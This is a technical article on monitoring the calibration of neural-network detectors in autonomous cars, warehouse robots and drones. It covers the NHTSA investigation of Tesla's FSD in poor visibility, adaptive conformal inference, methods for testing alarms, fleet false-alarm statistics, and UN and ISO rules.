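Fog makes this worse because it also affects the traffic behind. Suppose a driver approaches a stopped car at 90 km/h and first sees it from 50 metres. The driver travels 25 metres during a one-second reaction time, then brakes at 5 m/s² over the remaining 25 metres and still hits the car at about 70 km/h. A car on a motorway should therefore keep moving slowly to a hard shoulder, an exit or a service area if it can, and it needs enough working perception to get there.

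The choice is easier for a warehouse robot, whose engineers can let a fairly weak alarm stop it. At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 2 m/s², it stops in 1.3 metres. Nothing is likely to hit it at high speed, and standing still usually only delays its work.

A flying drone can't respond to an alarm by switching off its motors. A multirotor can hover, but hovering drains the battery and requires a good estimate of the drone's position, which may come from the camera that caused the alarm. A fixed-wing drone can't hover at all. Landing immediately is safe only if nobody is below, and the drone would have to check for people with the detector that is in doubt. Operators can prepare by surveying landing sites before the flight and keeping enough battery to reach one. A drone that is three minutes from its nearest site and has four minutes of power left has one minute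 to resolve the alarm before it must head there.

### The Tesla investigation

US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's widely used Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes under a person's supervision, warns drivers too late. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes how Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone. Tesla also added a system to detect when glare, fog or dust degraded the cameras' view. A camera-only car can't respond to an alarm by relying more on radar, so it depends heavily on slowing down or alerting the driver.

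NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. That stage usually precedes any recall, according to EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla*. In the document opening the engineering analysis, NHTSA estimates that 3.2 million vehicles have the system. NHTSA had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal, and was examining six more crashes that might be related, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

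In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's documents revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A late warning is especially dangerous when the system also misses the vehicle ahead, because the driver then gets neither a timely alert nor any braking for the obstacle.

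Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time.

Nine incidents can't show how often the system fails, since NHTSA gives no count of the drives in which it worked. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has raised concerns but has not yet reached a final finding.

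On 2 July 2026, the day it closed the investigation into unexpected braking, NHTSA asked Tesla for much more detail. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the time between four pairs of events:

- an obscurity first coming into view, and the system recognising reduced visibility
- recognition, and the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- first detection of reduced visibility, and an alert to the driver
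- the alert, and disengagement

It is right to ask for these intervals because the delays add up. If recognition took two seconds, the alert one more and the driver's response another three, a car at 90 km/h would travel 150 metres before the driver acted. These figures are illustrative, since Tesla's real ones are not public.

The letter also asks what confidence level triggers each alert, whether drivers can suppress it, and how many true and false alarms two versions of the detection system produced. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asks about changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards. Drivers tend to ignore an alert that sounds too often, which could be a good reason to make it quieter, but a driver who is looking elsewhere may not notice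 a yellow icon.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. By early October there seemed to be no published reply, no recall and no announcement that the investigation had ended. Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep parts of its reply confidential, so the intervals may never become public.

The case is about detecting degraded visibility. Nothing public shows that Tesla's system monitors calibration. The case is relevant because a calibration monitor would also need to recognize a problem, raise an alert and get a response, and could fail at the same steps.

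### Adjusting the error bars while driving

A stored correction may not fit the weather that set off the alarm, so the system can instead adjust its error bars as outcomes arrive. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposes a simple method for this.

Take a model that predicts the distance to the car ahead. To get an interval that misses the true distance 10% of the time, engineers collect the model's past errors and choose a half-width that 90% of them don't exceed. This works if new errors resemble the old ones. Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed 10% with a working level α_t and updates it after every outcome:

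α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target of 10%, err_t is 1 if the true distance fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. A lower α_t gives a wider interval. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, so α_t stays constant on average when 10% of the intervals miss.

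The guarantee needs no assumption about the weather or the model. Over the first T outcomes, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

If α_t falls below 0, the interval covers every distance and can't miss, so α_t rises. If α_t exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. The level α_t therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how far the number of misses can differ from its target.

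With α₁ = 0.10 as the starting value, the bound is 181/T, where T is the number of outcomes. It is still 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and reaches one point after 18,100, which takes about two and a half hours at two outcomes a second.

### Why a long-run guarantee doesn't protect a given minute

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream, so a car can have the right share of misses over a day and far too many in one patch of fog. At worst, when easy driving has raised α_t to nearly 1, the method could miss more than 220 times in a row before the interval covered everything, which would take nearly two minutes at two outcomes a second.

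In a milder, more realistic example, the errors follow a bell curve and fog makes them 1.6 times as large, so the interval misses 30% of the time. α_t has to fall from 0.10 to about 0.01 to bring the miss rate back to 10%. It falls by only 0.001 per outcome on average at first, and more slowly as the miss rate improves. After about 145 outcomes, the interval would still miss about 14% of the time, and a car at 90 km/h would have driven 1.8 kilometres.

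With a larger step, the intervals adjust faster but become unstable. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row would take α_t from 0.10 to below zero, and the interval would then cover every distance. Gibbs and Candès recommend larger steps where conditions change more, but warn about these swings. In one of their tests, on stock prices, the miss rate stayed close to its target even during the 2008 financial crisis, but they measured it over windows of 500 trading days. The test is good evidence for the long-run claim, but it doesn't show how the method would perform in a minute of fog.

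Engineers can get some protection over short periods by capping α_t at its starting value of 0.10. The arithmetic behind the proof then limits the misses in any stretch of T outcomes to 0.1T + 21. In a minute with 120 outcomes, at most 33 intervals can miss, or 28%. However, the cap keeps intervals wider than necessary on easy roads. The limit also depends on the system giving an interval that covers every distance when α_t falls below zero. Such an interval gives the planner a reason to stop, because the object could be anywhere, so the method still requires a safe way to stop.

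### Wrong outcomes in the update

The guarantee applies only to the errors that the system records, so if a proxy outcome is wrong, the method controls the wrong error rate. Suppose the system counts half of its misses in fog as hits because the tracker loses the object before the miss can be recorded. The update will hold the recorded miss rate at 10% while the true rate settles at 20%. Skipping unresolved cases is better than counting them as hits, but the remaining objects may still be the easier ones.

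Errors in the other direction make the intervals too wide to be useful. If the radar measures the wall behind a pedestrian in 15% of cases, those recorded distances fall outside any sensible interval. The update then widens the intervals until they reach some of the walls, and the car brakes for empty road.

The most dangerous use would be to adjust a detection threshold this way, with err_t recording whether the detector missed an object. When no sensor detects a pedestrian, the system records no error, so the update would raise the threshold slightly and the detector would miss more people. A threshold set by conformal risk control on fully labelled images avoids this feedback loop, so it is safer to keep that threshold fixed until people have labelled new recordings.

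The car should stop updating its error bars whenever the sensor that supplies the outcomes has an alarm of its own. It should then use the widest error bars it has used recently, because error bars frozen in clear weather would be too narrow.

### Returning to normal and repairing the cause

The car also needs a rule for ending its response. It can collect evidence of recovery the same way it collected evidence of a fault. Suppose the share of correct boxes among those scored 0.8 fell to 60% and has now returned to 80%. A bet on recovery multiplies the evidence by 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 for each correct box and by 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for each wrong one. The evidence takes about 75 outcomes on average to reach 1,000, or 38 seconds at two outcomes a second.

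The scores may have recovered because the car slowed down, which reduces motion blur and gives the detector more frames of each object. If the car returns to full speed at once, the problem may come back. Raising the speed in steps and checking the outcomes at each step would show whether it does.

The lasting repair depends on which vehicles raise the alarm. If only one car has a problem, and has it in all weather, the cause is probably a dirty lens, a damaged windscreen or a disturbed sensor calibration, and correcting its confidence scores would only hide the fault. If many cars raise the alarm soon after an update, the operator should restore the old software first and then investigate. A gradual change across the fleet in one season is a better reason to fit a new correction to the confidence scores.

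Engineers can fit a new temperature within days if the fleet already has the recordings. Retraining takes longer and can change any detection, but unlike a new temperature, it can help with missed objects. After either change, the engineers have to reset the thresholds and restart any monitor that compares new outcomes with old ones, or the change itself could set off another alarm.

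## Testing the monitor and showing that it works

The responses in the previous section help only if the alarm is right and comes in time. Before release, a team should therefore show four things:

- The confidence scores are calibrated to within a stated limit in every condition of the operational design domain.
- After a dangerous change, the alarm comes early enough for the planned response.
- False alarms are rare enough for the whole fleet.
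- Few dangerous changes, out of a stated number tested, raise no alarm at all.

The monitor's settings have to stay the same in all the tests. Otherwise a team could pass the false-alarm test with a monitor that almost never raises an alarm, then make it more sensitive for the other tests.

### Limits on calibration and alarm delay

The calibration limit should apply to the worst value that the data allow, which is the measured gap between the confidence score and the share of correct outputs, plus the margin of error. If the limit is 10 percentage points, a measured gap of 4 points passes with a margin of error of 5 points but fails with a margin of 8. Too little data widens the margin and so counts against release.

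Suppose a team tests a system in 24 conditions, and the system has at most a 5% chance of passing the test in any condition where it is badly calibrated. A system that is badly calibrated in even one condition then has at most a 5% chance of passing all 24 tests, so the team doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. However, if a well-calibrated system has a 90% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it passes all 24 only 8% of the time. To raise that chance, the team needs either more data per condition or fewer conditions.

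The longest acceptable alarm delay depends on how far the vehicle can safely travel before it responds. For a car at 48 km/h with a one-second reaction time, Vassilev and colleagues calculate a stopping distance of 25.84 metres on dry asphalt and 50.72 metres on wet. Each further second of delay adds 13.4 metres on either surface. They also cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated vehicles, with delays of up to 8 seconds when the system disengages. With an 8-second delay, the car would need 145 metres to stop on wet asphalt.

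An average delay isn't enough for this comparison, because the planned response has to allow for the slow cases. The simplest monitor described earlier took 825 metres on average to detect a fall from 80% to 60% correct, but in about one case in 20 it would take more than 1.75 kilometres.

The results also have to include changes that never raised an alarm. If a monitor catches half the changes after 30 seconds and misses the rest, reporting only a 30-second delay would be misleading. The earlier rule of about 3 divided by the limit applies here too, so a monitor has to catch all of about 60 independent test changes to support a miss rate below 5%, and all of about 300 to support one below 1%. These figures apply only to the kinds of change the team thought to test.

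### False alarms across a fleet

If false alarms occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of none in 1,000 independent hours is exp(−1,000r), which is about 5% when r = 0.003. A test of 1,000 hours without a false alarm therefore supports a rate below about 3 per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence.

For a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive one hour a day, the test result is consistent with up to about 30 false alarms a day.

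| Hours tested | False alarms | Upper limit per 1,000 hours | Upper limit for the fleet per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.7 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

Whether 30 false alarms a day is tolerable depends on how the car responds. Each driver would get about one a year, which does little harm if the car only widens its safety margins. But 30 needless stops a day in motorway lanes would be unacceptable, so it makes sense to set a separate limit for each response, with the strictest for stopping.

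A good monitor can also fail a short test by bad luck. If its true rate is one false alarm per 1,000 hours, it has only a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without one.

The test hours have to be independent and cover the right conditions. If rain at night makes up 0.5% of driving, 1,000 hours contain only five hours of it. If the monitor raises no false alarms in those five hours, the result supports only a rate below 0.6 per hour, so a car could still raise one every 100 minutes on rainy nights. The hours also don't count if engineers used the same recordings to choose the alarm threshold, since they could have raised the threshold until the alarms stopped.

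### Replaying recorded drives

Replay is the natural first test: engineers feed recorded sensor data to the detector and monitor as if the vehicle were driving. They pick drives in which the weather or light changes, such as when a dry road turns wet or the vehicle enters a tunnel at noon. People can label the recordings in advance, so the team knows when calibration actually changed. The team can also run every new version of the software on the same drives.

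The replay has to deliver each outcome at the time it would arrive on the road. If tracking in hindsight takes four seconds to produce a label but the software supplies it at once, the measured delay is four seconds too short, which is 100 metres of driving at 90 km/h. Running the monitor twice, once with human labels and once with proxy outcomes, shows how much of any failure comes from the proxies.

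Recordings of real transitions from dry to wet conditions are scarce, so a team may join a dry recording to a wet one. This tests an abrupt change, but rain often builds up over minutes, and a monitor that detects the abrupt change can miss a gradual one. Replay also can't test whether slowing down after an alarm would have helped, because the car keeps its recorded speed.

### Fog and rain halls

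Engineers can set and measure the weather in an indoor hall. Fadl, Schön and colleagues describe tests in one such hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*. They placed a dummy pedestrian, a vehicle and a ball at ten distances, between 5 and 50 metres, from a parked car with cameras and lidar. They recorded rain at five rates from 20 to 100 millimetres per hour. They also filled the hall with fog until visibility fell to about 8 metres, then recorded for about ten minutes while visibility rose to 100 metres.

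The table gives the scores of two detectors for the pedestrian. They kept only detections that scored at least 0.5.

| Weather | Distance | YOLO11x | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | Not detected | 0.87 |
| Fog, 10 m visibility | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |

These results show how the scores respond to weather, but not whether they are calibrated. The study looked at the scores for one dummy and didn't count false boxes, so DETR's score of 0.87 in heavy rain could be justified or far too high. A calibration test would need many different objects, as well as scenes without a pedestrian, where the detector could falsely report one. Repeated frames don't help much, and the 29,404 fog images came from filling the hall with fog only ten times.

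The recordings could still be useful for testing a monitor. Because nothing in the scene moves, engineers can play the clearing fog backwards to imitate fog closing in. A car at 90 km/h would take four seconds to drive through the 100-metre-deep edge of a fog bank, so to imitate that, they would have to speed up the ten minutes of clearing fog about 150-fold. At the original speed, the reversed recording would imitate fog that thickens slowly.

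The measured visibility in the hall fluctuates as the fog meets the cold floor and walls, so Fadl and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 30 seconds. That is too long for timing a fast alarm against the visibility reading. The hall also has no wind or dust. Tracking in hindsight relies on a closer view of the objects, which the hall can't provide because neither the car nor the objects move, so the team has to test that source of outcomes elsewhere.

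### Simulated weather

In simulation, engineers can change one thing at a time and produce combinations that are rare on the road, such as a low sun, fog and a hidden stop sign. They also know every object's exact position. Vassilev and colleagues ran most of their tests in simulation because it is fast and controlled, but they warn that simulated data alone is not enough for high-risk settings. They used data from a real test vehicle to check the findings qualitatively.

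The team should do this check with numbers, for example by rebuilding a recorded drive or a hall test in the simulator and comparing the scores, the share correct and the alarm times. If the monitor raises an alarm after 15 seconds in simulated rain but after 40 seconds in the matching real rain, the simulated delays are not evidence for release. A distance monitor might react to the artificial look of the images instead of the rain, so the team should also run it on simulated clear weather, where it should raise no alarm.

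### Deliberate faults

Engineers can test the monitor by deliberately causing dangerous changes that have nothing to do with the weather. Naveed and colleagues list missing values, wrong data formats and bugs in the software pipeline among the causes of failure in service, so these tests should include some of those faults as well as damage to sensors.

| Fault | How to produce it | What should react | What the test can miss |
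|---|---|---|---|
| Smeared lens | Put a marked film over part of the lens | Blocked-lens check | Real dirt that spreads or dries |
| Shifted camera | Turn the mount by a measured half degree | Comparison between sensors | Slow movement from heat or vibration |
| Faulty update | Load the wrong temperature file | Start-up check and outcome monitor | Subtler errors in a retrained model |
| Lost outcomes | Disconnect the radar from the monitor | Missing-data warning | Radar data that arrive but are wrong |

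Some faults, such as a small smear, may leave the scores as well calibrated as before, and a calibration alarm would then be false. The team should first measure calibration on labelled objects with the fault in place, and increase the fault in steps until the calibration error passes the stated limit. The monitor should raise an alarm at about that point.

It helps to ask which check should catch each fault. In the earlier example, the faulty update set the wrong temperature, which raised a score of 0.80 to 0.94. A monitor that uses outcomes would need about 60 of them to detect this, or 30 seconds of driving at two outcomes a second. The car could also run a few stored images through the detector at start-up and compare the scores with stored values, which would reveal the error before the car moves. That check would not detect a dirty lens, because the stored images don't pass through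 it.

### Silent operation on a fleet

A team can install the monitor on customers' vehicles and record its alarms without letting them affect the driving. Our example fleet collects 30,000 hours in three days. If those hours were independent, recording no false alarms would support a limit of one a day across the fleet. But three days in November contain the same few weather systems, so the hours aren't independent. Running the monitor silently through all the seasons gives much better evidence.

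The main gap is dangerous changes that raise no alarm, because nobody has a reason to look at those drives. To find them, people have to label a random sample of the driving without alarms. If they label 300 one-minute stretches and find no dangerous loss of calibration, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all stretches without an alarm contain one. The fleet drives 600,000 minutes a day, so almost 6,000 dangerous minutes a day could still pass without an alarm. A team can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily from bad weather and weighting the results, but silent operation is still much better for measuring false alarms than missed ones.

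It also doesn't show what happens after an alarm. Drivers never receive the alerts, so the team needs separate trials to measure how quickly they would respond.

### Computing load and shared failures

The monitor can make driving less safe if it slows the detector. Vassilev and colleagues note that reaction time depends on the computing power available. At 30 frames a second, the software has 33 milliseconds for each frame. Rahman and colleagues' ten-frame monitor and its detector together took about 31 milliseconds on a workstation, which leaves about 2 to spare.

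If the two together took 40 milliseconds per frame and the software processed every frame in order, a backlog would build up. After ten seconds, the detector would be processing an image 1.7 seconds old, and a car at 90 km/h would have travelled 42 metres since the camera took that image. Skipping frames avoids the backlog but gives the tracker fewer frames to use. The team should therefore test on the vehicle's own computer, in crowded scenes, and report the longest processing times as well as the average.

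A CUSUM chart or a simple betting-based test needs only a few calculations per outcome. Most of the computation goes into producing those outcomes, for instance by tracking objects or comparing sensors.

The monitor may also fail when the detector does, especially if it uses the same camera or the detector's internal features. Tests with deliberate faults can miss this problem. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the faults that engineers create but only 60% of the cases in which the detector becomes dangerously overconfident without a deliberate fault. If such cases make up 1% of driving, 0.4% of driving is dangerous without an alarm, four times the 0.1% that engineers would estimate from the fault tests.

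The team should collect the detector's own failures from labelled drives and report the monitor's miss rate on them separately from its miss rate on deliberate faults. If the first rate is much higher, a check with a different sensor will probably help more than a better threshold. The two sensors should not share a clock or power supply, because a single fault could then stop both.

### The UN rules on automated driving

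In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted the rules under two agreements because the agreements have different member countries.

One version is a draft UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. It was therefore not yet in force in October 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official told AFP he expects it to enter into force in January 2027.

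The other version is a global technical regulation under an agreement that includes the United States. Each country is expected to start its own process for bringing it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) does not list calibrated confidence among the topics the draft covers, which include driving performance, the manufacturer's safety management, the test environment, monitoring after deployment and a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough).

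A numerical limit on calibration would also not fit the drafts' general approach. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft's general performance requirements as qualitative. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

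According to Sidley, the rules require manufacturers to describe the operational design domain, including weather and lighting. A proposed guidance text, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, covers operation outside the domain, so a manufacturer will probably have to explain how its system recognises that it has left the domain. But a system can recognise fog correctly and still produce badly calibrated scores in it.

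In-service monitoring under these rules also seems to differ from monitoring calibration. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group, discusses reporting thresholds based on injuries that need medical attention and vehicles that need towing. If a detector became overconfident without causing a crash, neither threshold would trigger a report.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the global regulation but objects that its validation provisions give no clear benchmark for "sufficient". It also says that nobody can yet measure whether a system drives as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The group has an interest in lighter rules, but it is right about the missing benchmark. The manufacturer will therefore have to choose the limits for a calibration monitor and defend them in the safety case.

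Separate UN rules cover systems that a driver supervises. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, allow for such a system failing to recognise certain environmental conditions, because the driver is expected to stay in control. Relying on the driver is a weak safeguard if the driver gets no warning, which is the concern in the Tesla investigation.

The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. China told the UN forum's working group that its own regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. In the United States, NHTSA is accepting comments on an update to its voluntary guidance until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *US Activity on Update to the Automated Driving System Guidance*.

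### ISO, UL and robot standards

A team can also use three voluntary standards to build its safety case. ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system performs inadequately, such as when glare blinds a camera. Developers who follow it set acceptance criteria, find the conditions that trigger such hazards and keep watching for new ones after release. One of its methods for reducing risk is to restrict the operational design domain, which requires the vehicle to detect when it reaches the domain's boundary.

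ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach to AI components in road vehicles, from the choice of data to monitoring in use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. Developers who follow it should address what happens when a vehicle leaves its operational design domain, and track measurable signs in service that the safety case may no longer hold. A calibration monitor could supply one of those signs.

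None of the three appears to set a numerical limit on calibration error. A team that cites them should still check the current editions clause by clause, especially ISO/PAS 8800, which is the most likely to address how developers should treat a network's uncertainty.

Standards for industrial robots and driverless warehouse trucks, such as ISO 10218 and ISO 3691-4, instead rely on protective functions and set reliability levels for them. One such function is a laser scanner that stops the machine when someone comes too close. A common level, performance level d, allows between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. This rate covers faults in the protective system but not a neural network's high-confidence errors.

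Engineers can often keep the neural network out of the protective function. If a warehouse robot's detector becomes overconfident, the robot may choose a bad route or drop a box, but its safety scanner should still stop it before it hits a person. An outdoor robot or drone that relies on a neural network to detect people has no such backup, so its safety case depends much more on calibration.
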